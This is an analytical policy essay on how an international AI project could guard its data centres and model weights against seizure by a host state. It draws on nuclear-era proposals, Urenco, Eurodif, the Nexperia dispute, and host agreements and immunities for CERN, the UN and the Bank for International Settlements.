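A country that took in an American AI developer against the US government's wishes could face pressure through trade. Britain announced a technology partnership with the United States in September 2025, and the US had suspended it by December. Piper (2026) reports in *Tech and the special relationship* that President Trump was frustrated by a British tax on digital sales and by slow progress on farm trade, neither of which had much to do with the partnership. Piper also recalls that Trump threatened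 in March to cut off all trade with Spain because it would not help with strikes on Iran. Under similar pressure, the new host would have to weigh the project against its trade with the United States, and could itself end up enforcing American demands on the project.

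## Spreading data centres over several countries

A project can also stay where it is but put some of its equipment in other countries, so that no single state hosts enough to be worth seizing. The first full statement of this idea is *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the US State Department published in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the consultants.

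### Strategic balance in 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a treaty banning atomic bombs would fail even with inspections, because countries would still own the plants that make bomb material. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the production plants and the stockpiles, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

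The Authority's plants would still have to be on some country's territory. In 1946 the important atomic plants, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all in the United States, so other countries could only trust American intentions or build their own. The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to include a plan for distributing plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. A country that received a plant could choose the site and use the electricity, but the countries themselves would be chosen on security grounds.

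The consultants expected that a host country could seize its plant. The Authority could not hold out against a national army, and any United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". Other countries would be protected by having similar plants of their own, so a seizure need not put them at a disadvantage. It would also give them unmistakable warning, since only the Authority could lawfully run such plants and nobody would have to guess at the government's motives. The consultants estimated that the government would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. To preserve that delay, they wanted stockpiles kept small and, where possible, "denatured", meaning mixed with material that made them hard to use in a bomb.

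The balance of plants between countries would take years to build, and the United States would have its own plants throughout. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presented this to American readers as an advantage, since their country would be ahead if the plan broke down. Other governments could see that too. The plan was never tried, because negotiations over a revised version, the Baruch Plan, failed.

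### A worked example with 100 units of compute

In an AI project, data centres would take the place of the plants. If soldiers entered one, staff in other countries would soon notice and could disconnect it. They could then carry on with the remaining chips while their governments decided how to respond. How much this helps depends on what the seizing state and the rest of the project each have left.

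Suppose a project has 100 units of compute, 50 of them in one host state, and can run a million copies of its current model. Training that model took 300 unit-months, meaning 100 units working for three months. The next one will take 600. The host then seizes its 50 units. (All these numbers are invented, and they assume that half the chips take twice as long.)

If both sides hold the weights after the seizure, each can run half a million copies of the current model, or put all its chips into training and have the next model in twelve months instead of six. The seizure halves both sides' speed and puts neither ahead, which is the result the 1946 consultants wanted.

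If only the host holds the weights, it can still run half a million copies, while its former partners have 50 units of chips and no model to run on them. They can spend six months retraining the current model and then twelve training the next, which they would finish six months after the host. Alternatively, they can go straight to the next model and catch up with the host after a year, but they will have no model until then. If only the partners hold the weights, the host has chips but no model to run on them.

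| Units seized by the host | Host's time to train the next model | Partners' time to train the next model | Partners' time to retrain the current model, if they lack the weights | Host's time to retrain it, if the host lacks the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 months | 8.6 months | 4.3 months | 10 months |
| 50 | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 70 | 8.6 months | 20 months | 10 months | 4.3 months |

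With 30 units, a host has little to gain from seizure unless it ends up with the only copy of the weights, and even then its partners can recover in a little over four months. With 70 units, the host ends up well ahead whether or not its partners keep a copy.

Where the engineers live can change these results. If they live in the host state and stay there, the partners have to train a new team. If that takes six months, then after an even split the host would finish the next model in month 12 and the partners in month 18. With 70 units, the partners would still finish first, in about 15 months, while the host would take 20. Once AI can do the engineers' work, as in MacAskill's scenario, a side that has the weights can run as many AI engineers as its chips allow.

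Other chips in the host state matter even more, because a government willing to seize the project can also requisition data centres from the country's cloud companies. Suppose the host state has 50 units of suitable chips outside the project and the partner countries have only 10. If the project had split its own 100 units evenly, the host would have 100 units after the seizure and the partners 60, so the host would need six months to train the next model and the partners ten. The partners would match the host only if the project had put no more than 30 units in the host state.

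In general, the host and its partners have equal compute when the host's share is (100 + p − d) / 2, where d is the host's other domestic compute and p is the partners'. If d exceeds p by 100 units or more, the formula gives zero or less, so the host would have at least as much compute as its partners even if the project put all its chips abroad.

These figures describe the first year or so. Chips wear out and better ones replace them, so a host that loses its foreign suppliers gradually falls behind. Partners that make chips or chipmaking machines would therefore be in a stronger position after three years than after three months, if the contest lasted that long.

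### Where AI differs from uranium

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report expected knowledge to spread but plants to stay where they were built. It estimated that American theoretical secrets might save a rival about a year, but the rival would still need a programme lasting many years to make a bomb. Model weights differ from both knowledge and plants because they contain the result of the expensive work and can be copied quickly. Two terabytes of them pass through a ten-gigabit connection in under half an hour. A host state could copy the weights months before it seized a data centre, and nobody abroad would notice the copying or have any warning of the seizure.

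A country that openly seized a data centre might also not face the year of delay. A country that seized a reactor in 1946 still had to make plutonium and then bombs, but one that seizes a running data centre with the weights in it can use the model the same day. Encrypting the weights is the nearest equivalent to denaturing the nuclear stockpile.

A small lead may also matter more. Suppose the host has 100 units and the partners have 60, and that having the next model doubles the speed at which its owner can develop the one after it. If the host gets the next model in month 6, it gets the successor in month 9, a month before the partners get the first of the two. Whether AI speeds up research that much is uncertain, but if it does, a split that is only roughly equal gives much less protection than it did for plutonium.

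Finally, the example treats the partners as one country. If eight of them share 50 units equally, each has 6.25, and the host has eight times as much as any of them. The partners can match the host only if all eight train a model together over long distances.

### Training one model at distant sites

During training, thousands of chips process different examples and must combine their results to update the same weights. In the simplest arrangement they do this at every step, usually every few seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange is about two terabytes and takes sixteen seconds over a link carrying a terabit per second, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

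Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposed putting the computing clusters of an American-led allied project inside the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. He thought that a cluster spread over several countries would cost more, be harder to secure and monitor, and make it harder to reassure rivals that nobody was training a model in secret. He cited a 2022 experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train when the chips were far apart.

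That figure is now out of date. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In January 2025 its researchers described a version that needs roughly a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and in April 2026 they reported training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over fairly ordinary connections. The Covenant-72B project, published in March 2026, trained a model with 72 billion weights over the public internet. That run used roughly a fortieth of the computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a 2023 model, so it was still far from the frontier.

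Large companies use faster private links. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres. In November 2025, Microsoft connected a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that both could work on the same model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that developers could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, is even easier to divide, because most of the work is running the model, and the sites only need to send each other the results and the updated weights.

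A rich project could therefore afford to train a model across distant sites. But with the cheapest methods, every site trains a complete copy of the model, so a project that used DiLoCo in five countries would put the weights within reach of five governments and their spies. It could instead put different layers of the model in different countries, so that no site held all of it, but then the sites would have to exchange data constantly and losing one would stop the run. Pluralis, a start-up, reported in 2025 that it had trained models of up to 8 billion weights in this way over slow connections, but nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model.

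Distance hardly matters for running a finished model. Belfield suggests sending the weights to a licensed body in each participating country, and that body would serve local users. In the worked example, this would put the partners in the better case, where both sides hold the weights. It would also give each partner the means to break away.

### Two ways to share uranium enrichment

European governments tried both arrangements in the 1970s, when they wanted to enrich uranium for power stations without depending on the United States.

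Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and set up Urenco, which enriches uranium in centrifuges. It has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, and opened a fourth in New Mexico in 2010. Each has less than a third of the capacity. If the Dutch government seized the plant at Almelo, the other three could keep enriching uranium and might still supply most of Urenco's customers.

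No partner has ever tried to seize control, so Urenco is evidence that the arrangement can work commercially for half a century among friendly countries, but only weak evidence of whether it would survive a hostile partner. Urenco also failed to protect its designs. In 1974 and 1975, Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge plans and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Having plants in several countries did nothing to prevent this and gave more people in more places access to the plans. For the American plant, Urenco's governments later insisted on a "black box" arrangement, which lets the Americans use the centrifuges without learning how to make them.

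France founded Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company, in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and built a single plant for it at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10% stake through a joint company with France. The Shah also lent $1 billion towards construction, and Iran was to have the right to buy a tenth of the output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and demanded its money back. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. The two countries settled in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran kept its stake but never received any enriched uranium, and the plant closed in 2012.

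Iran's own cancellation weakened its legal claim, and many governments were glad that it got no uranium. But Iran had no plant outside France from which to take its share, so once France refused to supply it, Iran could get only money from its shareholding. A foreign government that invested in an AI project with all its data centres in one country would be in the same position.

### Nexperia, a company that two governments pulled apart

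Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its head office is in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and its owner, Wingtech, is Chinese. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), Nexperia makes silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and cuts, packages and tests the chips in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. About 70% of its shipments used to come from one Chinese plant, in Dongguan.

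On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The government said that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, was improperly moving technology and money to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). At the request of other Nexperia board members, a specialist court in Amsterdam then suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The government says ministers had no part in the court's decision (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025).

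The Dutch authorities now controlled the head office and the shares, but not the factories in China. On 4 October the Chinese commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. Many chips made for European customers were held up because, as DW explains, Nexperia sent parts from Europe to China for finishing and then back again. Within weeks Honda had to stop a car plant in Mexico for lack of chips, although the Dutch announcement had said that regular production could continue.

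Both governments then partly backed down. China began to exempt some exports at the start of November, after a trade deal with the United States, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. But the company remained split. The Chinese managers had stopped taking orders from the head office, which no longer sent them wafers, and the Amsterdam court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026).

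Each half has since been replacing what it lost. Nexperia China announced in August that it had a domestic supply of wafers, after 330 days without foreign ones (DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026)). Its head told Yicai that its three main product lines would no longer need foreign parts by the end of the year. The Dutch half is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, up 9.3% on the previous quarter (Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026)). That is still only about 75% of the quarterly average for 2024.

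Nexperia booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of its Chinese units, compared with operating income of about $414 million for 2025 before one-off items (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

The courts have also split along national lines. A court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company (China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of its Chinese lawsuit, including a demand for all the shares in Nexperia free of charge, and set fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive still thinks the company's two halves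 could reunite (TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026), though the court-appointed officials are now looking for new investors.

Control of Nexperia's plants depended on where they were. Wingtech owned the whole company but lost control of the plant in Hamburg, and the Dutch authorities took control of the shares but not of the plant in Dongguan. Neither the Dutch nor the Chinese government could take the whole company, and to that extent the case supports spreading an AI project's facilities over several countries.

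The case is less encouraging about deterrence. The Dutch government intervened even though most of the company's products passed through China. The parties also did not agree that any single act was a seizure. The Dutch government cited poor management and security of supply, Wingtech called the intervention expropriation, and China presented its export ban as a response. Governments hosting an AI project might likewise spend the first weeks, which could matter a great deal, arguing about whether one of them had seized anything.

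Nexperia had also divided its work by stage, so each half lacked something the other had. After the split, its Chinese half took eleven months to replace its foreign wafers. An AI project that trained its models in one country and ran them in another would have the same weakness. Each host country could hurt the others, but a dispute would stop everyone's work. The 1946 plan called for similar plants in each country. An AI project with full data centres and a copy of the weights on both sides of a border could likewise keep working immediately after a split.

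### How much in one country is too much?

If the partners mainly fear being shut out, as Iran was, they need enough compute and a usable copy of the weights outside the host state to keep their own services running. The host's exact share of the chips matters less. A project with 70% of its chips in one country could still meet this condition, though training would be slower after a split.

If they fear that the host will become much more powerful than everyone else, the limit is (100 + p − d) / 2. A host with few chips of its own could take far more than half of the project without ending up with the most compute, although it might end up with the only weights. For a host with a large AI industry, the limit is less than half.

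MacAskill's proposal puts 50% of the compute in the United States, which has by far the largest AI industry. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted was there. Suppose the project owns 100 units and the nine founding countries have another 200 outside it, 150 in the United States and 50 elsewhere. If the United States seized the project's compute on its territory, it would have 200 units and the other eight founders would have 100 between them. The two sides would be equal only if none of the project's compute were in the United States.

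The 50% figure works much better if the project owns nearly all the advanced chips. With only 20 units outside it, 15 of them American, the balanced share is 45%, and if the United States seized half the project's chips, it would have 65 units against 55. MacAskill wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and a ban on unapproved frontier training elsewhere, so the project might own a large part of the total. But the draft treaty does not limit how many chips members or their companies may own for running models, and a government that has just broken the treaty could use those chips for training.

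Forethought justifies the 50% American share by saying that American data centres make the project more attractive to Washington, and that electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the United States than in the other likely founding countries. These are good reasons for a high American share, but they have little to do with balance between the countries and do not make 50% safe.

The draft treaty is also vague about where the other half must be. It has to be on the territory of a founding "country or countries", so all of it could be in Canada, and the United States would then need to pressure only one government. Spreading the data centres over more countries helps, but the United States could still turn a modest share into a majority if one other host gave in. If it had 30% of the total and three other countries had a little over 23% each, winning over one of them would give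 it about 53%.

Besides spreading data centres over several countries, MacAskill wants to split the keys to the weights and share off-switches. But keeping the weights from the United States would not be enough if it still had the engineers and 200 units of compute, because it could retrain the current model in six weeks at the rates in the worked example.

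## How a host agreement protects an organisation

An AI project could ask each government that hosts its data centres to promise not to seize them. International organisations have relied on such promises for about a century. The usual form is a host agreement, a treaty between the organisation and its host state that lists what the state's officials and courts may not do. Some clauses grant immunity, a legal bar on acting against a person, organisation or property. Others make premises or archives inviolable, meaning officials may not enter or touch them without the organisation's consent.

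### From founding treaty to host agreement

CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, followed the usual steps, starting with a founding treaty between states. Twelve states signed the original version of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971) on 1 July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The treaty gave CERN legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

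CERN then made its own host agreement with the Swiss Federal Council, the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955). The two sides signed it in June 1955 and backdated it to May. CERN had begun building in Switzerland in 1954, before it had a host agreement.

A host agreement binds only the state that signs it. When CERN expanded from Switzerland into France, it needed a second agreement, which it signed with France in 1965. That agreement gave CERN legal status only on the land it leased. Taittinger (1972), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that a revised text would extend this status to the whole country, because CERN was about to build a much larger accelerator, mostly on French soil. CERN's other members did not adopt a protocol to grant it international status until 2004 (CERN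 Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004)).

An existing organisation can add hosts more quickly. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks with its head office in Basel, has signed agreements with Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and Canada since 2021 for its new research centres. The British agreement took effect on the day of the final signature, while the French one took sixteen months. An AI project with data centres in five countries would need five agreements. Any weights stored at every site would be only as safe as they are under the weakest agreement.

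### Why a company cannot simply sign one

French law defines an international organisation as an institution created by an international agreement, made up of states, and with its own international legal personality (Journal officiel's *Ordonnance 2022-533* (2022)). A company meets none of these conditions. American law similarly requires the United States to take part in the organisation under a treaty or an act of Congress.

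A government can make promises to a company by contract or statute, but the company exists under the law of some state, which that state can change, and no other government is a party to the promise. If the host breaks the promise, the company can sue in the host's courts or perhaps bring an investment claim for compensation.

Some bodies that look private have immunities. The Bank for International Settlements is legally a company with shares, and its founders included a group of American commercial banks led by J.P. Morgan. Private investors held some of the shares until 2001. Its protection comes from the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), in which Switzerland promised six other governments that it would grant the bank a charter and not change it without their agreement. Switzerland has also given immunities to Gavi and the Global Fund, two health foundations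 under Swiss law with governments on their boards. Switzerland's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) has a category for "quasi-governmental" organisations.

A project with the legal form of a company can have immunities if governments back it. Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's proposal, had immunities in Washington while it belonged to governments and lost them when it became a private company in 2001. Anthropic could probably get immunities only if several governments first founded a body by treaty and that body took over Anthropic's weights, leases and staff. If the new body instead hired Anthropic to build models, as MacAskill suggests, Anthropic would remain an ordinary American company, and the US government could still give it orders.

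### What each clause forbids

The United Nations (1946) adopted a convention on its own privileges and immunities before it had a permanent home. Governments have often used this convention, and a similar one from 1947 for the UN's specialised agencies, as models when inviting a new organisation to settle on their territory (UIA, *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies*, 1988).

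Under the UN convention the organisation's premises "shall be inviolable". CERN's agreement with Switzerland forbids Swiss officials to enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of the director-general or an authorised deputy. This applies to bailiffs and safety inspectors as well as police. The protection in France is slightly narrower, covering only CERN's buildings, fenced land and underground installations.

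Archives are inviolable too, and the UN's are inviolable "wherever located". Officials may not read, copy or remove the organisation's documents, and a court may not demand them as evidence. The archives clause in CERN's Swiss agreement omits those words, which would matter to an organisation that kept files on somebody else's servers.

Immunity from "every form of legal process" keeps the organisation out of the host's courts unless it agrees to appear. A subpoena like those the US Treasury served on Swift would have no force against it. Even if the UN agrees to a lawsuit, the winner can't have the UN's assets seized to enforce the judgment. People with a genuine claim need another remedy, so the UN must provide one for contract disputes. The Swiss Confederation's *Host State Act* (2007) requires the government to obtain a similar commitment from every organisation it gives immunity to.

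The property clause comes closest to a ban on seizure. It protects the UN's assets from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference" by officials, judges or the legislature. Requisition means taking the use of something and expropriation means taking ownership of it, so an order to hand over computing time would breach the clause, and so would an act of parliament nationalising the project.

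The charter of the Bank for International Settlements (1930) goes further by making the bank's assets immune "in time of peace and in time of war", so Switzerland could not easily argue that a war had suspended the promise. The charter also rules out any "prohibition or restriction of gold or currency export or import", since foreign depositors would have little use for a bank that can't move its gold.

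Governments later worried that this wording was unclear and signed a protocol in Brussels in 1936. Its English text, printed in the Polish official gazette Dziennik Ustaw as *Protokół o interpretacji artykułu X układu z Niemcami* (1938), covers property that other people entrust to the bank, including when another institution holds it "for the account of" the bank. Gold entrusted to the bank would thus stay protected in a third party's vault, at least in countries that had accepted the protocol.

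The UN convention forbids censorship of the organisation's communications and gives it the right "to use codes", which today would include encryption. The organisation can also send sealed bags by courier with the same protection as a diplomatic bag, and a drive holding two terabytes of weights would easily fit in one.

UN staff are immune from legal action over what they say and do in their official capacity, and the host may not apply immigration restrictions to them. Only the most senior staff have full diplomatic immunity. Switzerland promised to make it easier for people invited by CERN, whatever their nationality, to enter, stay and leave. Similar clauses would help an AI project whose host wanted to expel its foreign engineers or keep them from going home. But the immunity belongs to the organisation, and the UN's secretary-general must waive it when it would obstruct justice and waiving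 it would not harm the UN.

If a member state and the UN disagree about any of this, they ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, which both have agreed in advance to treat as decisive. In a dispute between CERN and Switzerland, each would name one member of a three-person tribunal. If those two members could not agree on a president for the tribunal, the president of the International Court would choose one. Neither agreement sets a deadline for a decision, and neither the court nor the tribunal has police to enforce one.

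### The exception for national security

CERN's agreement with Switzerland has a clause that could undo much of this protection. Under Article 26, nothing in the agreement affects Switzerland's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) for its security. If the government uses this right, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow and agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. Taittinger describes a similar exception in the French agreement. The United States also attached a security reservation when it agreed to host the UN.

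This has mattered little for CERN. Its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, so a host that broke in would learn almost nothing beyond what is published. In one mundane use of the clause, CERN's *Tripartite agreement* with France and Switzerland on radiation protection and the safety of its facilities cites Article 26 in its preamble.

An AI project would have valuable secrets, and its host could easily describe them as a security matter. The US government did so in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a new model. A security exception like Article 26 would let a host present even a seizure as a lawful precaution, and the project would have to persuade a tribunal otherwise. The bank's 1930 charter contains no such exception.

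### How easily a host can withdraw its promises

Legal routes to immunity differ most in what the host must do to get out of them.

| Route | Who grants the immunities | How the host can end them |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty among several states, as for the Bank for International Settlements in 1930 | The host, by a promise to other governments | Only if the other governments agree |
| Agreement between host and organisation, as for CERN in Switzerland | The host, by a promise to the organisation | Two years' notice, after talks on changing the agreement have failed |
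| French interim decree | The French government | It lapses after 24 months at most, with up to 12 more if an agreement is signed but not yet in force |
| US International Organizations Immunities Act | The president, by executive order | The president can withdraw them at any time |

The Bank for International Settlements has the arrangement that is hardest to undo. Its statutes remain valid even if they conflict with "any present or future Swiss law", so the Swiss parliament could not override them just by passing a new law. CERN's agreement can be ended with two years' notice, which is longer than most AI models last but shorter than the life of a data centre.

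These treaties take time to negotiate, so some states have passed laws to speed this up. Switzerland's Host State Act lets the government conclude agreements without asking parliament for a new law each time. The Confederation decides the scope of the protection case by case, partly according to the organisation's legal status. Each agreement still has its own rules on notice. The French decree is a temporary measure that would have helped CERN in 1954.

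In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the president grant an organisation immunities by executive order and later limit or withdraw them. In 1983 President Reagan gave Interpol, the international police organisation, only some of the immunities in the Act. He left out the one that protects property from search and confiscation, which President Obama added in 2009. An AI project that relied on this Act would depend for its protection on the person most likely to order its seizure. The Act also gives less protection than the UN convention, since its property clause doesn't mention requisition or expropriation and it has no general rule that premises are inviolable.

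The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation is the World Bank's arm for investing in private companies. It had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, and Indian farmers and fishermen sued it over pollution. The Act gives organisations "the same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. When Congress passed it, foreign governments had almost complete immunity in American courts, and the corporation claimed the same. But since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments over commercial activities with a sufficient link to the United States. The Court held by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the immunity that governments have today. (The plaintiffs lost anyway, because lower courts found that their case was mainly about events in India.)

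Selling access to an AI model is commercial, so after *Jam* a project with only the Act's protection could face lawsuits from American customers or competitors. The decision does not apply to organisations whose treaties give them wider immunity in American courts, as the UN's does. A treaty that grants such immunity is therefore safer, although American courts will apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty if the two clearly conflict. The United States would then breach its obligations to the other parties, but its courts could not prevent it.

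### What proposals for a "CERN for AI" say about immunity

People who want governments to build AI together often cite CERN, usually for its pooled money and shared equipment. Chatham House is unusual in mentioning CERN's legal status. In an essay on an international laboratory for AI safety research, it argues that CERN's immunities and direct funding from governments insulate it from political pressure in a way that is impossible "for even national labs". That is partly reasonable, because no single government owns CERN or can dismiss its director. But the essay doesn't examine what the immunities cover, and CERN's hosts kept the security exception. CERN has also had less to fear from its hosts than a leading AI developer would.

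The most detailed legal discussion is in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes that Europe and partners such as Britain and Canada spend €30–35 billion over three years on trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its seven requirements for the legal form include competitive salaries, private funding, commercial products, members from outside the EU and a quick start, but not protection from a host government.

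They commissioned a comparison of six models, including CERN itself, and chose a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. They rejected an intergovernmental organisation because it would take too long to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, is a Joint Undertaking and was operating ten months after the European Commission proposed it.

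Their legal chapter doesn't mention immunities, but their choice might bring some. The regulation that governs EuroHPC applies the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities to it. The protocol makes EU premises and archives inviolable, and nobody may take legal or administrative measures of constraint against EU property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice. That court can give binding orders to member states, so it is a better forum for disputes than most host agreements provide. But the protocol would not automatically bind Britain, Switzerland or Canada, so data centres there would need separate agreements. And if national research centres ran the machines, as they do for EuroHPC, the staff would answer to a national employer.

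*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could build frontier models only by working together. The memo, published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, recommends a few core facilities and a management that can act quickly, but it gives the partnership no legal form or immunities. It warns against relying on chips that are in non-member countries or owned by foreign companies, because outsiders could cut off access. The partnership would have fewer core facilities than members, so most members would depend on the goodwill of a few hosts, and the memo doesn't discuss what would happen if a host turned against the other members.

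### Are weights archives, and are chips property?

The UN convention protects "all documents" that the organisation owns or holds. An AI project's lawyers could argue that model weights are documents, since they are an electronic record that the project made and keeps confidential. The host's lawyers could reply that archives are papers about an organisation's work, and that weights are more like a machine that does the work. Newer agreements leave less room for this dispute. Britain's 2021 agreement with the Bank for International Settlements begins its definition of archives with "all records", and many recent agreements name computer data. I know of none that names model weights.

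A treaty for an AI project could settle the matter in a few words.

Whether weights count as property or as archives matters because they can be copied. If they are only property, a host that copied them could say it had confiscated nothing, since the project still had the original. The UN's ban on "any other form of interference" would probably cover copying, but the American Act mentions only search and confiscation. If weights are archives, reading or copying them is itself a breach, though the project would still have to detect it.

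Sharing the weights can also weaken their protection. In 1987, in litigation over the collapse of the International Tin Council, Britain's highest court held that documents the council's staff had passed, with authority, to outsiders were no longer part of its archives. If an AI project sent its weights to a licensed body in each member country, as Belfield suggests, a court might treat those copies the same way.

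The UN convention protects the organisation's assets "by whomsoever held", which would clearly include chips that the project owns. It does not mention other people's assets in the organisation's hands, so a developer that rents almost all its computing power, as Anthropic does, would get little protection from that wording. The host could requisition the servers from the cloud company that owns them. The 1936 protocol of the Bank for International Settlements is a better model because it also covers assets that others have entrusted to the bank.

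The rule that premises are inviolable would help if the agreement treated a rented data hall as the project's own. This should be possible, since CERN lists its leases with France and Switzerland among its fundamental legal texts. But if the project rented only part of a large cloud campus, police could still enter the rest of the building, including the rooms with the power and cooling equipment.

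### What the host can do from outside

A host state can respect the inviolability of a data centre's premises and still shut it down by cutting off its electricity. The 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters in New York addresses this risk. It requires American authorities to use their powers to keep the site supplied with electricity and other services, and to treat the UN's needs in a shortage as equal to those of essential federal agencies. The same promise would be a larger commitment for a data centre than for an office building. A one-gigawatt data centre needs five times the roughly 200 megawatts that CERN draws at its peak. CERN voluntarily shut down its accelerators two weeks early to save power during Europe's energy shortage in 2022, but a government could force such a shutdown by cutting supply from the grid.

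Network links are also only partly protected. The ban on censorship protects official communications, and it may cover the data that sites exchange while training a model. But it doesn't oblige anyone to provide a fast connection or repair a damaged cable. It is doubtful whether a paying customer's conversation with a chatbot counts as an official communication.

A host agreement may give an AI project only partial protection from export controls. The UN convention exempts "articles" for the organisation's official use from import and export bans, so the UN can ship its own computers out of a host country. Weights sent over a network may not count as articles, and selling access to customers may not count as official use. CERN's agreement with Switzerland is narrower, since it lifts import and export bans only for publications. An agreement with the host also does not affect American controls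 on chips made elsewhere.

These agreements also do not stop a host from giving orders to everyone the organisation deals with. The US government's orders against Anthropic in February 2026 did not involve entering a building or taking property, so the company could have had all the UN's immunities and still lost its federal customers.

Many of the people a project needs may also fall outside the agreement. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* reports that CERN employed about 3,200 people and had about 13,000 associated personnel, mostly scientists and engineers attached to institutions elsewhere. A government can order a national university to recall its staff, and it could order an AI company to recall its engineers. Contractors on CERN's site need a separate agreement between CERN and both host states to settle which country's law applies to them.

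Employees who are citizens of the host get less protection than their foreign colleagues. CERN's Swiss staff are immune for official acts, but only those on a short list agreed between CERN and the government are exempt from military service. If Switzerland mobilises, CERN may only request a deferral for Swiss staff who are not on the list. When the United States joined the UN convention in 1970, it refused to exempt its own citizens from national service or from tax on their UN salaries. A host could therefore call up the engineers it most wanted without breaking its agreement, and in a California project, much of the technical staff could be US citizens.

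The last gap is that the host could control the organisation's director. Officials may enter CERN if its director-general agrees. If choosing the director were an ordinary decision in MacAskill's proposal, the United States could use its majority to appoint someone who would let its officials in.

### Clauses for an AI project

An agreement written for an AI project could borrow the UN's wording and add some clauses of its own. In plain words, they might read:

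- **Weights.** The project's archives include its model weights, code, training data and decryption keys, wherever they are. Nobody may copy them without consent, and copies that the project lends to members or customers remain part of its archives.
- **Rented equipment.** Chips and buildings that the project rents have the same protection as those it owns, for as long as it rents them.
- **Power and connections.** The host will not order anyone to cut the project's electricity, water or network links. In a real shortage it may reduce the supply only as much as for other large users, and with enough notice to move the work elsewhere.
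- **Exports.** The project may move weights, chips and spare parts between its listed sites without a further licence. States that supply the chips sign this clause too.
- **Suppliers and customers.** The host will not forbid anyone to work for the project, sell to it or buy from it, except under general laws that apply equally to other companies.
- **People.** Citizens of the host have the same protection as foreign staff, including exemption from call-up. Named contractors are covered while they work for the project, and anyone may leave the country.
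- **Consent.** The director may let in firefighters. Any other entry, and any waiver of immunity, needs the votes of two thirds of the member states, with the host's vote left out.
- **Security.** The host may act without consent only against an immediate danger to life. It may stop a machine for that purpose, but may not use or copy what is on it.
- **Notice.** The host may not withdraw for at least five years after giving notice, so that the project has time to build elsewhere.

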